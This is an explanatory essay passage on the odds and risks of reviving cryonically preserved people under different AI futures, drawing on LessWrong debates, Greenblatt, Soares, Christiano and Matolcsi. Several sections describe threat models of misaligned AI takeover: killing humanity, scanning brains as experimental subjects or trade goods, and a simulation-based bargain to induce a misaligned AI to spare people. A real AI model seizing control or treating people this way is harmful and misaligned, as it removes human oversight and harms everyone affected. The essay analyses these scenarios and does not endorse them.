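Story credits Francesca Minerva, in *The Ethics of Cryonics* (2018), and Tena Thau, in *Cryonics for all?* (2020), with noticing earlier that cryonics might end in a trap. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) includes the same general worry among the ethical questions about cryonics, namely whether it could be a bad investment even if revival became feasible.

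Thau makes a case, based on a general principle of beneficence, for governments to pay for cryonics, encourage it or even require it. Thau thinks objections based on autonomy, cost and population can all be met. Thau considers the most serious challenge to be that the people who carry out revivals might inflict suffering on those they revive. This challenge is much harder to answer for a compulsory scheme than for a private choice, because the government would be imposing the risk on people who never agreed to it.

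How a person is revived affects how much power the revivers have over them. Holding someone with a biological body takes guards and locked doors, and the prisoner might escape or get a message out. An emulation depends completely on whoever controls the computer, who can pause it, copy it, change its speed or refuse to delete it. Running emulations at high speed also makes outside rescue close to useless. If an abusive virtual world ran at 10,000 times normal speed and a regulator took one week to shut it down, its residents would experience about 190 years there.

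Legal status could also affect how preserved people are treated. *Survey* includes an imagined future in which they remain legally dead, so laws protecting human research subjects do not cover them. Researchers copy one mind millions of times and use the copies for experiments, as laboratories use HeLa cells, which have been grown from a single patient's tumour since 1951. In a contrasting story, the law recognises preserved people as persons, and a court punishes them for conduct that was normal in their century.

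The person who started the thread compared two bad revivals. In one, a well-meaning scientist trying to repair someone keeps them in a half-conscious delirium for 1,000 subjective years. In the other, a rich sadist gets hold of a preserved mind and tortures it. The poster thought the first was at least ten times as likely as the second, perhaps a hundred times, but added that some people would find the torture more than a hundred times worse. For those people, the torture would account for more of the expected harm, even though it is less likely.

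These stories are invented, and the thread asked for pessimism, so they aren't evidence of how often such things would happen. Some also depend on many things going wrong at once. One commenter listed the conditions for future people to keep their ancestors in a punitive zoo, starting with a general agreement to punish individuals for the crimes of their generation, and judged the combination very improbable. Another pointed out that if copies of a mind were cheap and had no rights, some people would probably give a few of them pleasant lives out of pity.

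### S-risk and the individual trap

People worried about AI and cryonics often describe the danger as an s-risk. Researchers who try to reduce s-risks define them as risks of events that would cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts, where "significant" means large compared with the suffering they otherwise expect in the future. These outcomes are distinct from extinction, which is less bad under many value systems. A future can also involve an s-risk without being bad overall. For example, a future with 10^35 happy beings and an extra 10^25 miserable ones would involve an s-risk but might not be an existential catastrophe.

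The main concern about AI in this literature is indifference to suffering. An indifferent AI might create suffering minds whenever they were even slightly useful, for example as workers or in simulations of Earth's past. A cruel faction might also threaten to create suffering to extort concessions from a compassionate one.

A trap concerns one person's life, so a preserved person could fall into one even in an otherwise happy world. An s-risk could also come true without harming any preserved person, since most of the victims in these scenarios are new minds. The danger an s-risk poses to people now in storage therefore depends both on how likely it is and on how likely the suffering is to include them.

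The same researchers warn against judging such dangers one scenario at a time. If there were ten separate ways for a revival to go terribly wrong, each with an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%

It is fair to warn against dismissing traps just because each story sounds far-fetched. But listing many bad scenarios does not show that each has a 1% chance, and people could also list many ways for a revival to go well.

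### Whether preservation adds exposure

An AI that wanted human minds could get them from living people. One Alcor member, who agreed on LessWrong that AI catastrophe makes cryonics a worse deal, doubted that a misaligned superintelligence would be more likely to use preserved people than living ones. Cryopreservation damages brain structure, which the AI would have to reconstruct. Reconstruction might be easy for it, but scanning an intact living brain would probably be no harder.

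Story's example of the experimenters is weaker if revival comes soon. A person preserved in 2026 would be a rare specimen in 2300, but in 2050 billions of living people would remember the 2020s. The early superintelligence that many supporters hope for would shorten storage and remove much of the reason to treat a preserved person as a historical curiosity. Preserved people would still be rare, however, if an AI had killed everyone else.

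However, a dying person is not choosing between being preserved and staying alive. Without preservation they would be dead and, unless something could reconstruct them from other traces, out of reach of any AI. Let q be the chance that someone dies before an AI takeover, t the chance that the takeover leads to a trap for them if they are still alive, and u the chance that it does if they are in storage. Their total exposure is

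without preservation: (1 − q) × t

with preservation: (1 − q) × t + q × u

Signing up therefore adds q × u. If t and u are equal, a young person with a 10% chance of dying before the takeover increases their exposure by a ninth. An old person with a 90% chance of dying first increases it tenfold, because death would otherwise probably have spared them. The chance of a good revival is also multiplied by q, so age raises the chances of good and bad revivals in the same proportion.

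The comparison with the living is still a useful test of consistency. A person who would gladly accept a medical treatment that kept them alive through an AI transition already accepts t. If they refuse preservation because of traps, they need a reason to think that u is higher than t, or that life after revival would offer less than continued life.

One such reason is that living people can respond to events by voting, moving away, refusing a company's terms or withdrawing consent. A participant in the same LessWrong discussion observed that if forced uploading were announced in advance, the living could still choose death before it happened. The Alcor member replied that a superintelligence that wanted to upload someone would hardly warn them in time to prevent it, unless the threat was useful in bargaining. Anyone who acted on earlier signs would be making an irreversible choice on very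 uncertain evidence.

The reply is persuasive if an AI far more capable than its victims takes over suddenly. It is less persuasive if the danger is a greedy company, a repressive government, or a loss of control spread over many years. Living people would then have time to see what was happening and to resist or bargain, but preserved people would depend on others to do so for them.

### The chance of a bad revival and the share that are bad

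"The risk of a bad revival" can mean either the share of revivals that are bad or the overall chance that a person has a bad revival. A LessWrong member illustrated the difference with a million possible futures, in 1,000 of which someone revives a given person. If 700 of those revivals are terrible, the share is 70%, but the overall chance is 700 in a million, or 0.07%.

This member thought that only the share of revivals that are bad mattered, and argued that declining cryonics would raise it. Someone who declines and asks never to be revived will wake only in futures where a superintelligence ignores their wishes, and many of those futures are bad. Suppose that signing up leads to 1,000 revivals, 700 of them bad, and that declining leaves ten, all of them terrible. Declining raises the share from 70% to 100%, but it reduces the number of futures in which the person suffers from 700 to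 10.

The same member also appealed to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. If the universe keeps branching, the fraction of it that contains a given person shrinks every second, and the member did not let that affect any decision. Another participant replied that a person can consistently count all the later branches as their own future, in which case nothing shrinks. The participant also gave an example that counts strongly against judging by the share. If a person faces ten minutes of severe suffering followed by certain death, adding ten trillion years of very slightly milder suffering improves the average moment but makes the person's fate far worse.

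Costs aside, whether preservation is worth having depends on the share of revivals that would be bad and on how good or bad the revivals would be. The overall chance of revival determines how much is at stake. A person who says that "most revivals would be bad" and one who says that "a bad revival is very unlikely" may agree completely about the future if both think any revival is unlikely.

### Instructions, conditions and cremation

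Cryonics clients commonly leave instructions about revival. They can say whether they would accept emulation or only a biological body, and how reliable the technology should be before anyone uses it on them. Refusing emulation would protect against the accelerated virtual world if the revivers obeyed. But it would also rule out the route that practitioners think is most likely to become feasible and that most expect to arrive first.

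Such conditions restrain only revivers who respect them. In the earlier example of 1,000 revivals, a client's strict conditions might prevent 200 of the 300 good ones because scrupulous revivers decide the conditions have not been met. Hostile revivers would ignore the conditions, so all 700 bad revivals would still happen. The share of revivals that are bad would rise from 70% to 87.5%, and the client would be no safer. Conditions are more useful for preventing honest mistakes, such as a well-meaning doctor attempting revival with immature technology.

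An order to destroy the brain is different, because no reviver can undo it once someone has carried it out. Nectome's clients can name events that should trigger cremation. Such an order is probably unusual with traditional cryonics providers, though a client might be able to arrange one.

The trigger helps only if it leads to cremation more often in futures with bad revivals than in futures with good ones. Suppose there would otherwise be 700 bad revivals and 300 good ones, and the trigger prevents 80% of the bad and 20% of the good. That leaves 140 bad and 240 good revivals, so the bad share falls from 70% to about 37%. If the trigger instead prevented half of each, the bad share would stay at 70%. Useful triggers are hard to write in advance because early signs of an AI takeover may look much like early signs of an AI boom that ends well.

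Clients also have to trust the provider to act. The Alcor member, who considers cryonics companies not very competent, would rely on such an order only if they personally knew a capable, trustworthy employee who had promised to take responsibility for it. Cryonics staff have chosen to work at keeping people preserved and might well hesitate to destroy someone on an ambiguous warning.

The law may give cryonics organisations little reason to follow a client's instructions. *Cryopreservation and current legal problems*, a study of how English law deals with cryonics, describes clients as vulnerable to exploitation before and after death. It warns that organisations may be taking no risk, because they face no penalty if they do not perform the services. The preserved client cannot complain. A relative or independent trustee with the power to enforce the instructions would help, but only while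 that person was alive and paying attention.

Technical protections for emulations have a similar weakness. Publishing the software that runs them would let outsiders look for flaws, but flaws in open code can persist for years, and whoever physically controls the computer can usually bypass the software. A legal right to be paused or deleted on request would give an emulation a way out of Story's virtual-world trap if courts enforced it against the company, but it would not restrain an AI that had taken control from the courts.

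Cremation is the only one of these measures that would work against such an AI, and it would have to happen before the AI took over. A fast takeover might leave no time between a clear warning and the loss of the facility. A client who wanted this protection would have to arrange for cremation to be triggered early, on weak evidence, and accept that it might destroy them just before a future in which they would have been glad to wake.

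## Would those in control choose to revive preserved people?

Preserved people have no say in what happens to them once someone else controls the tanks, which is why a client might want an order for cremation. They also cannot ask for revival. Even if the technology existed, they would be revived only if whoever controlled it wanted to revive them.

Early estimates gave a substantial chance that preserved people would be refused revival. Kaufman's estimates for lack of interest and for a ban on simulated people together imply a 57% chance that people would go ahead, and Harris put the chance of society's permission at 80% at most. Both were thinking of human decision-makers. Superintelligence makes this step matter more to the overall odds, because it could make the technical steps nearly certain to succeed without making anyone more willing to revive people.

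### Keeping, reading and reviving

An estimate that gives a single probability for "they choose to revive" combines three separate choices. The first is to keep the brain undamaged, which for someone stored in liquid nitrogen requires regular deliveries of more nitrogen. The second is to scan the brain and store the result. The third is to revive the person, by repairing them or running an emulation, and then let them live.

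P(they choose to revive) = P(they keep) × P(they read, given that they keep) × P(they give a life, given that they read)

If the three figures are 50%, 80% and 10%, the chance of revival is 4%. But someone with these beliefs could also say there is a 40% chance of the AI "saving" preserved minds.

Kaufman estimated the last two acts separately, giving a 30% chance that nobody would want to extract the information and only a 10% chance that nobody would want to run the person afterwards. The lower second figure makes sense for human revivers, who would be unlikely to pay for a scan unless they wanted the person back. A misaligned AI, however, might have a use for the information without having any reason to revive the person.

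Scanning a preserved brain could also end its physical preservation. Some scanning methods destroy the brain, and even after a harmless scan the AI might see no reason to keep the brain cold. The person would then exist only as a file, which someone would have to maintain and eventually run to revive them. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, estimates how many people would die if misaligned AI seized power. In the discussion below it, Greenblatt agreed that an upload nobody ever unpauses counts as dead.

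### Whose wishes an aligned AI serves

Preserved people may not be among those an aligned AI is meant to serve. If the AI serves the owners of one company, revival depends on whether a few people care about it. If it serves a government, revival depends on politics, and preserved people can't vote. Yudkowsky once proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI aims at what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. Somebody would still have to decide whether "humanity" includes preserved people.

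Preserved people would probably do best if AI served many people separately and each could spend their own share of the wealth. Revival would then need only one willing sponsor. Suppose that 1,000 people could afford to revive someone and that each independently has a 1% chance of wanting to. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 99.996%

Suppose instead that revival needs the approval of five institutions, each with a 90% chance of agreeing. The chance that all five agree is about 59%. The first society gives much better odds, even though almost everybody in it is indifferent and almost everybody in the second is in favour. The 99.996% figure is too high because people's attitudes would not really be independent, but needing one sponsor rather than five permissions should still be an advantage.

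David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) relies on the same feature of a good future for a different purpose. He hopes that people will still have different values and be free to act on them, so that a few could pay for an unusual project that doesn't interest most others.

### Why people might want to revive them

Unlike nearly everyone else who has died, preserved people asked to come back. Max Marty, an entrepreneur who has signed up with Alcor, described the conditions in his contract in *Freezing to (not) death* (2021), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking. He wants revivers to have already revived a certain number of people preserved in a similar state, and to give him the body of someone about 30 years old if they can.

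Such conditions leave a reviver with less to guess, but they can also conflict. If everyone preserved to a given quality refused to go first, nobody could start reviving them without overriding someone's instructions. Marty also imagined spouses agreeing that neither should return alone. If one spouse's brain were beyond repair, honoring that agreement would keep the other in storage forever.

Cryonics organisations have a duty to their clients, and the people who run them have some personal reasons to honour it. Marty told Clearer Thinking that everyone on Alcor's board has signed up and that many of them have relatives in storage, which he compared to investors putting their own money into their fund. Part of each client's fee goes into a trust that pays for storage and might one day help pay for revival research. Each person revived would probably want their own relatives back and so would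 support further revivals. But a provider with a few hundred clients is unlikely to control a superintelligence, so it would need access to somebody else's and permission to use it for revivals.

Cost should be a small obstacle in a rich future. By Harms's count, the two largest providers hold about 500 people, or one for every 16 million people alive. If reviving and supporting each of them cost 10,000 times as much as giving a living person the best available medicine, the total would add only about 0.06% to the cost of treating everyone alive. Kaufman's estimate of a 40% chance that extraction would cost too much seems far too high for a rich economy, though it may be reasonable for a poorer one.

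Historical interest is a less reliable motive. Marty thought scientists today would absolutely revive a well-to-do person from around 1800 if they could. He is probably right about the first such person, but the five-hundredth would teach historians much less. Historians might also be content to read a person's memories, if software could search a scan for them without running the person.

Relatives want the person back, so a record of the person would not satisfy them. Their interest is strongest for people who died shortly before revival became possible. If someone preserved in 1980 were still in storage in 2200, their only living relatives would be descendants who had never met them.

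If humans stay in control, become very rich and leave one another free to pursue odd projects, these motives together seem enough to make revival more likely than not for someone whose brain is well preserved. Each of those conditions could fail even in a world that most people would call a success.

### Why "aligned" does not mean "would revive"

Preserved people are legally dead, so the law generally treats them as remains, without the rights of a living person. An AI instructed to respect everyone's legal rights could therefore ignore preserved people and still follow its instructions correctly. Legislators could give them some legal standing, but living people would have to push for it.

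Voters might see revival as a privilege for people who could afford cryonics, or object to it on religious grounds. Delay could prevent revival as effectively as refusal. A preserved person does not suffer by waiting, and the next decade's methods will always be a little safer, so each government has a defensible reason to leave the decision to the next one. At the 1% annual risk of failure in the earlier illustration, a century of delay would leave a 37% chance that anyone was left to revive.

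A ban on emulation could come from good intentions. People who had just lived through a dangerous AI transition might forbid running human minds on computers, because copies are easy to abuse and fast copies could become powerful. Kaufman's estimate of a 10% chance of such a ban may be too low for a society that has learned to regulate AI strictly. Biological repair would still be legal, but practitioners mostly expect emulation to arrive first.

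Lawmakers could also allow emulation but doubt that the result is the person who died. Marty told Clearer Thinking that if he died in 20 years, he would have about a one in three chance of coming back, not counting merely running as a simulation. If the people in charge agreed with him, they would see an emulation as a stranger with the client's memories. Creating one would not keep the promise to the client in their view, so they would no longer find the arguments from consent and duty convincing.

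A benevolent AI might even decline to revive preserved people on moral grounds. In an online debate about whether AI would be kind to humans, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that after enough reflection he would probably give beings alive in 2022 no more weight than others who could exist instead. On that view, the resources needed to repair a damaged brain would be better used to create somebody new, who would need no repair. Paul Christiano replied that this degree of impartiality is rare, and he doubted that humanity would give up most of its concern for existing beings, however long it reflected.

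Christiano is probably right about the living. Preserved people are a harder case because it is unclear whether they still exist and have a claim on others, or no longer exist and have none. An AI that counted only total happiness would have little reason to revive them, so their revival depends on someone in control who thinks promises and past wishes still matter.

### What an indifferent AI would do with the tanks

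Soares argues that an AI with no interest in humans would kill them, both to use the energy around them and because people who have built one superintelligence might build another to compete with it. Greenblatt agrees that a completely indifferent AI would kill people, but thinks a misaligned AI would often have at least a small reason to spare them. He guesses that if misaligned AI takes over, about half of the people then alive would die in expectation, with about a 25% chance of extinction.

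He is optimistic because he thinks sparing people would take the AI little time and few resources. The AI might have to build shelters and move people into them before it wrecked the environment. He expects this to delay the AI's industrial expansion by probably less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Keeping people only as uploads might take closer to a trillionth.

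All of this concerns living people. Some of it applies to preserved people too, and some of it does not:

| Consideration for living people | Does it carry over to preserved people? |
|---|---|
| The AI wants the Earth's matter and energy | Yes; it would clear the tanks away with everything else |
| Humans might build a rival AI | No; preserved people can't build anything |
| Killing people could make a takeover easier | Only indirectly, through the loss of staff and deliveries |
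| Sparing people costs very little | Even more so; a few hundred people at a handful of sites need no food or shelter |
| The AI could just leave people alone | Not for those in liquid nitrogen, because a neglected tank runs dry |
| A tiny priority may never get any attention | Even more so; 500 people are easier to overlook than eight billion |

Greenblatt takes the risk in the last row seriously. Human organisations almost never get round to goals that are very small, need very few resources and are unrelated to their other work. He thinks an AI might be better at this during a vast industrial expansion, but he does not count on it.

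His 75% chance that humanity avoids extinction is therefore not a good estimate of the chance of revival after a takeover. Many living people would survive if the AI merely refrained from harming them, but preserved people would need it to revive them, or at least to let other people do so.

In one outcome that participants in this debate have raised, the AI gives living people a choice between freezing and death. Living people and those already preserved would then share the same fate, because the AI would be running cold storage for a large part of humanity and could include the people already in storage using almost no extra resources.

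### Curiosity about evolved minds

An AI that took over the Earth might want to understand where it came from, or what other evolved species are like. Human brains would be among its few samples, and they would be irreplaceable and take few resources to keep. Preserved people might also hold memories of decades that nobody alive remembers.

But this is a motive to keep and scan preserved people, not necessarily to revive them. Once the AI has a good scan, it can study the scan indefinitely, and it may be able to predict what the person would do without running them in any way that amounts to a life. If it does need to run them, it would be as an experimental subject, which is how one of Story's trap situations begins.

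For an AI curious about humans, undamaged living brains would be better samples than preserved ones, and the AI could also watch how living people behave. So although curiosity makes it more likely that the information in preserved brains survives, it adds little to the chance that preserved people are revived to a life worth having.

### Trade with alien civilisations

Even an AI that cared nothing for humans might keep them as something to sell. If it spread through space and met an advanced alien civilisation, the aliens might offer matter or energy for human minds, out of kindness or interest. The AI would not need to think this likely. Let p be the chance of finding a buyer, b the price and s the cost of storage. Keeping a mind is worthwhile when

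p × b > s

If a buyer would pay a million times the cost of storage, any chance above one in a million is enough.

Soares accepts that an AI might scan brains for this reason, but he points out that the plan depends on the competence and compassion of strangers who would have countless other uses for their resources. A buyer might run a person in a zoo billions of years from now, or alter the person's mind first, and most people would call the whole process death. But he has also suggested that humans who survived AI might one day buy and run the stored minds of aliens whose own AI had killed them, so some aliens might do the same for humans.

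Participants in the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* disagreed about what the AI would keep to trade. One argued that stored copies of people would be the most flexible goods, since the AI could offer them to both curious collectors and altruists, and could rebuild the people later for a buyer who wanted them alive. Another pointed out that if no buyer ever comes, a paused copy is as good as dead. Greenblatt thought it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted to treat people in a way they would consider as bad as death. He also expected that running some uploads would take so few resources that any motive to do it would be enough.

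This is the argument for sparing humans that best fits preserved people. Living people would be stored for a long time and then might be woken among strangers, which for most of them is a poor substitute for going on with their lives. Cryonics clients have already chosen something similar. A buyer who cared about people's wishes might particularly want those who had asked to live again.

An AI that wanted human minds for trade would gain almost nothing from preserved people if it had scanned everyone alive, because it would already have billions of minds in better condition. Preserved brains would be valuable to it mainly if a takeover had killed nearly everyone before the AI thought of scanning them. It would then have to act before the tanks ran out of liquid nitrogen, unless the brains were chemically fixed.

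### A slight concern for existing beings

Christiano has argued that an AI might care about people a little. Humans devote well over a millionth of their resources to the interests of creatures too weak to demand anything. Humans are also our only example of highly intelligent minds, so it would be odd to feel sure that an AI would devote less than a millionth of its own resources to such creatures. AI systems also learn from human writing, and developers reward them for behaving kindly. Christiano is not reassured about AI takeovers in general, though. In a remark that Matolcsi quotes, he said a takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

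Soares replies that an AI could care about "the preferences of weak agents" in very many ways, most of which would not lead to anything people would want. It might grant wishes that ruin the people who make them, or change people into something it prefers. The argument he was answering did persuade him that there is at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of an AI keeping humans around and altering them. Others expect competition to gradually eliminate such concern, since AI systems that devote no resources to humans might outgrow those that devote some.

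Another objection is that an AI that liked having humans around "a little" might still use every star for something it liked more. A critic of Greenblatt pointed out that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. The expansion of space carries at least one star too far away to reach every second, so a month's delay to shelter people would put at least 2.6 million stars out of the AI's reach. Greenblatt answered that by "a little" he meant a willingness to accept small losses when they arise, of the sort that would stop most people from wiping out an alien species to gain one more galaxy.

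The objection about delay mostly doesn't apply to preserved people, since an AI could move or scan a few hundred brains without slowing its expansion. But they are less likely to benefit from the concern Christiano describes, which is for beings that exist and want things. An AI that had learned its values from human writing would also have learned how humans treat the dead, which is to leave graves alone and carry out wills within reason. At best, that would give it a reason to keep preserved people in storage, not to revive them.

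Christiano responds to the worry about unwanted help by saying that a kind agent would ask the people it was trying to help, and try something else if they objected. A preserved person cannot answer, but the AI could consult the instructions they left. It could also run the person's mind to ask them, but that would mean reviving them before it knew whether they wanted to be revived.

An AI with a mild liking for humans could also satisfy it without reviving preserved people, since new people would be easier to make than old ones are to repair. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes compared this to someone who wants a pet and settles for a plush toy. Slight concern for humans is therefore a fair reason to hope that an AI would not throw preserved brains away, but revival probably requires stronger concern. Greenblatt gives perhaps a 30% chance that a misaligned AI would be willing to spend more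 than a thousandth of its resources on keeping humans alive. Such an AI might well do the extra work of reviving preserved people.

### Bargaining with other agents

The most elaborate argument for mercy is that an AI might spare humans in the hope of a reward from someone it cannot communicate with. Philosophers and AI researchers call this kind of bargain acausal trade. Each party acts on a prediction of what the other will do. Matolcsi proposes a concrete plan for such a trade.

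Suppose humanity builds aligned superintelligence and settles a large part of the universe. People then run many realistic simulations of societies about to build superintelligent AI. When a misaligned AI takes over one of these simulated societies, they watch what it does. If it leaves people unharmed and, before it becomes much more intelligent, changes its own code so that it will never harm them, they reward it with ten real planets. Otherwise, it gets at most a server to run on.

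A misaligned AI that takes over in the real world cannot tell whether it is in such a simulation. Let p be the chance that it is. Sparing the Earth costs it one planet if it is in the real world and gains it ten if it is not. An AI that values planets equally should spare the Earth when

10 × p > 1 − p

which holds for any p above 1/11, or about 9%.

Soares doubts bargains of this kind for three reasons. First, the outcome of AI development may already be close to settled. If success required winning 75 coin flips, successful worlds would be so rare that they could hardly secure a single star for the others. Second, the winners might not know what the losers' AI wanted. Third, they might prefer to use their planets for something else. Matolcsi replies that the odds of success are nowhere near that bad, that the winners could learn each AI's goals through simulation, and that he would give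 up some of his own resources for the bargain.

Matolcsi's offer covers living people but not preserved ones. He would give the AI the full ten planets for leaving the living alone on Earth, but no more than two if it killed their bodies and ran them as uploads. Preserved people might still benefit, because people left free could keep refilling the storage tanks. But the AI would intervene only to stop humanity from destroying itself, so revival would depend on human medical research, perhaps under a permanent ban on advanced AI.

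Two of his other terms would help preserved people more. He would offer the AI up to ten extra planets for improvements to life on Earth that its inhabitants did not object to, and an AI might guess that revival counts as one. If the AI wanted only its own survival or some limited goal, he would ask it to build an aligned successor and hand over power in return for a guarantee. That would return preserved people to the aligned scenario, where there are better reasons to revive them.

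Cryonics supporters could also announce an extra reward for reviving preserved people. Reviving a few hundred people would take so little of the AI's resources that even a small reward might be enough, if the AI believed in the bargain. This argument has many untested steps, so for now it deserves little weight in any estimate of the odds of revival.

### Signing up as a signal, and revival without a brain

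James Miller, an economist who has signed up for cryonics, has suggested that signing up is strong evidence that a person really wants to come back, because few people do it and those who do spend money and face embarrassment. A superintelligence that cared about people's wishes might act on that evidence.

A LessWrong member had asked Miller to compare the probability that a superintelligence with full nanotechnology could use his DNA and frozen brain to make something that behaved as he does with the probability that it could do so from his DNA alone. Miller replied that the two might be fairly close if the superintelligence also had everything he had published in both cases, and he accepted that this was a valid argument against cryonics. He still thought that the signal was worth having and that more information would give a better result.

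To see how much this matters, let w be the chance that those in control want to bring someone back, and i the chance that they have enough information to do it. If 1 stands for a person who signs up and 0 for the same person if they do not, then, leaving all other risks aside, cryonics adds

w₁ × i₁ − w₀ × i₀

| Illustrative assumptions | With cryonics | Without | Added by cryonics |
|---|---|---|---|
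| Only the brain holds enough information | 50% × 60% = 30% | 50% × 0% = 0% | 30 points |
| DNA and writings are nearly as good | 50% × 60% = 30% | 50% × 50% = 25% | 5 points |
| As in the row above, but without the signal they are less willing | 50% × 60% = 30% | 40% × 50% = 20% | 10 points |

Someone who signs up has a 30% chance of revival in every row, but the rows differ in how much of that chance they would have had without signing up. A person who believes in powerful reconstruction should be more hopeful about returning but less willing to pay for storage, because storage adds less to their chance.

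Most people find the second row hard to believe. A human genome contains about 6 billion bits of information, nearly all of it the same in everyone. A brain has about 100 trillion synapses, so even one bit per synapse would be over 15,000 times as much. A million words of writing would add only a few megabytes. Much of the detail in a brain may have nothing to do with who the person is, but identical twins share their DNA and are plainly different people.

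The answer also depends on what counts as success. Miller was asked about something that would act as he does in similar circumstances, and an AI might manage that for a prolific author from their writing. Harris's definition requires at least half of the person's memories. People don't write down most of their memories, so the brain remains nearly indispensable by that standard.

Miller's questioner also asked whether signing up would impress a superintelligence as much as it impresses people. Miller replied only that signing up had perhaps made him want more strongly to outlive his natural death, and that his writings would reflect this. His two suggestions conflict. An AI that could rebuild a person from their writings could presumably also tell from them whether that person wanted to return, so it would learn little from a cryonics contract. If it couldn't tell, it probably couldn't rebuild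 the person from their writings either, and would need the information in the preserved brain.

As a sign that someone wanted to be revived, cryonics membership would mean more to human decision-makers. If reconstructing the dead became possible, they would face roughly 100 billion dead people, most of whom never said whether they wanted to return, and it would be natural to begin with those who had asked. A signed and witnessed letter would show the same wish at very little cost, though less convincingly than years of membership fees.

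## Combining the assumptions in one estimate

Whether anyone would revive preserved people depends heavily on who is in control, and so do the prospects for storage and technology. An estimate should therefore work out the chance of revival separately for each kind of future, weight it by how likely that future is, and add up the results:

P(revival) = P(enough information survives) × sum over futures of [P(future) × P(storage lasts) × P(technology arrives) × P(someone chooses to revive)]

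The last three probabilities are conditional on the future in question as well as on the earlier links.

### A worked example

This example assumes a 40% chance that the brain of someone preserved today holds enough information. That figure and every input in the table illustrate how the parts of the estimate fit together and are not forecasts.

| Future | Chance of this future | Storage lasts | Technology arrives | Someone chooses to revive | Adds to the chance of revival |
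|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned superintelligence | 45% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 11.66% |
| Extinction | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misaligned AI in control, storage intact at takeover | 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.16% |
| No superintelligence for a century | 20% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.72% |
| Total | 100% | | | | about 12.5% |

The first row, for example, is 0.40 × 0.45 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 11.66%. Aligned superintelligence accounts for 93% of this person's total.

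Some inputs are better supported than others. The extinction and misaligned rows add up to 35%, which is within the range that published estimates of AI catastrophe can support. The willingness figures rest on arguments about motives, without data. A 50% chance that storage lasts a century corresponds to an annual failure risk of about 0.7%, slightly lower than the 1% in the earlier illustration. According to the Prindle Institute's *The Pascal's Wager of Cryopreservation*, James Bedford became the first preserved person in 1967 and is still in Alcor's care. He has been in storage for more than half a century, but a single case is weak evidence about the odds.

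Averaging each link over the four futures and then multiplying the averages would give too low an estimate. Storage would average 0.595, technology 0.555 and willingness 0.485, and the result would be 6.4%, about half the correct figure. Extinction would lower all three averages, so the same 25% risk would count three times. *How long will Alcor be around?*, an online post that models the survival of storage, warns against treating correlated events as independent.

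The 12.5% estimate includes the risk of human extinction. If humanity avoids extinction, the estimate rises to 12.5% ÷ 0.75, or about 17%. This is more comparable with the 2013 LessWrong survey, where the average answer was 22.8% assuming no global catastrophe. The same post calls that average startlingly high and puts the probability at least a hundred times lower, so even an estimate built from moderate-looking inputs can be far from what a careful sceptic believes.

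### What happens when the inputs change

The next table changes one assumption at a time. It also gives the ratio of good to bad revivals, on the simplifying assumption that every revival under misaligned control is bad and every other is good.

| Change to the example | Chance of revival | Good revivals for each bad one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 76 |
| Extinction 70%, other futures shrunk in proportion | 5.0% | 76 |
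| Extinction 70%, all of the increase taken from aligned superintelligence | 0.9% | 4 |
| Misaligned AI's willingness to revive 0.5 | 14.0% | 8 |
| Willingness under aligned AI 0.4 | 6.7% | 40 |
| Information survives in 15% of cases | 4.7% | 76 |

If the chance of extinction rises from 25% to 70% and the other outcomes shrink in proportion, aligned superintelligence falls to 18%, misaligned control to 4% and a century without superintelligence to 8%. Every route to revival becomes 40% as likely as before, so the ratio of good to bad revivals stays the same. If the increase comes entirely from aligned superintelligence, the result is much worse, because that removes nearly all the good revivals and none of the bad ones. The effect of greater pessimism about AI therefore depends on which futures become less likely.

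The last row uses Harms's estimate of how often a typical client's brain gets enough cryoprotectant where it matters most, which is not quite the same as how often it keeps enough information. With this estimate, poor preservation, which the client and the provider can do something about, would lower the odds about as much as a rise in extinction risk from 25% to 70%.

The ratios are also sensitive to how often revivals go terribly wrong under aligned AI or without superintelligence. If only 1.3% of these revivals did, there would be as many bad ones among them as under misaligned control in the original example. At 5%, good revivals would outnumber bad ones by only about 15 to 1. Botched repairs and badly run virtual worlds might thus cause more bad revivals in a generally good future than a misaligned AI would, because many more revivals happen in such a future. On the other hand, a misaligned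 AI with a slight concern for humans might give some of the people it revived a decent life, so counting every revival under misaligned control as bad is too harsh.

### Extinction shrinks the bet, but bad revival can reverse it

Let V be the value of a good revival, k how many times worse than death a bad revival is compared with how much better a good one is, and C the cost of signing up. Then

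net value = [P(good revival) − k × P(bad revival)] × V − C

In the original example, the bracket is 0.1238 − 0.0016k, so preservation has positive value before subtracting its cost as long as k is below about 76. Raising the probability of extinction to 70% and reducing the other probabilities in proportion multiplies the whole bracket by 0.4, which doesn't change this threshold. Preservation may no longer be worth its price, but if it was worth having for free before, it still is.

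If misaligned AI's willingness to revive people rises to 0.5, the bracket becomes 0.1238 − 0.0162k, and the threshold for k falls to about 8. For someone with a k of 10, who considers a bad revival ten times as bad as a good one is good, the bracket is about +0.11 in the original example and +0.04 with extinction at 70%, but −0.04 with the more willing misaligned AI. In that last case, the person should refuse preservation even if it is free, although their chance of revival has risen from 12.5% to 14%.

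How large k could be depends mostly on how long the bad life lasts. Story's accelerated virtual world held a person for 500,000 subjective years. If a good revival brings 4,260 years, and a bad year is as bad as a good year is good, k is about 117, and even the original example gives a negative result. But this assumes that every bad revival lasts that long and no good one does, when emulations could also spend 500,000 years in a life they enjoyed.

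### Near superintelligence helps the dying more than the young

The example describes someone preserved today. Whether a living person should sign up also depends on when superintelligence arrives, because it might make preservation unnecessary. The relevant date is when medicine reaches longevity escape velocity, the point at which it extends remaining life expectancy faster than time passes. Some people expect this soon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in August 2026 that cures for most disease would be possible in about five to ten years (quoted in *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease*). Curing most disease would not necessarily stop ageing, but it would be a large step towards doing so.

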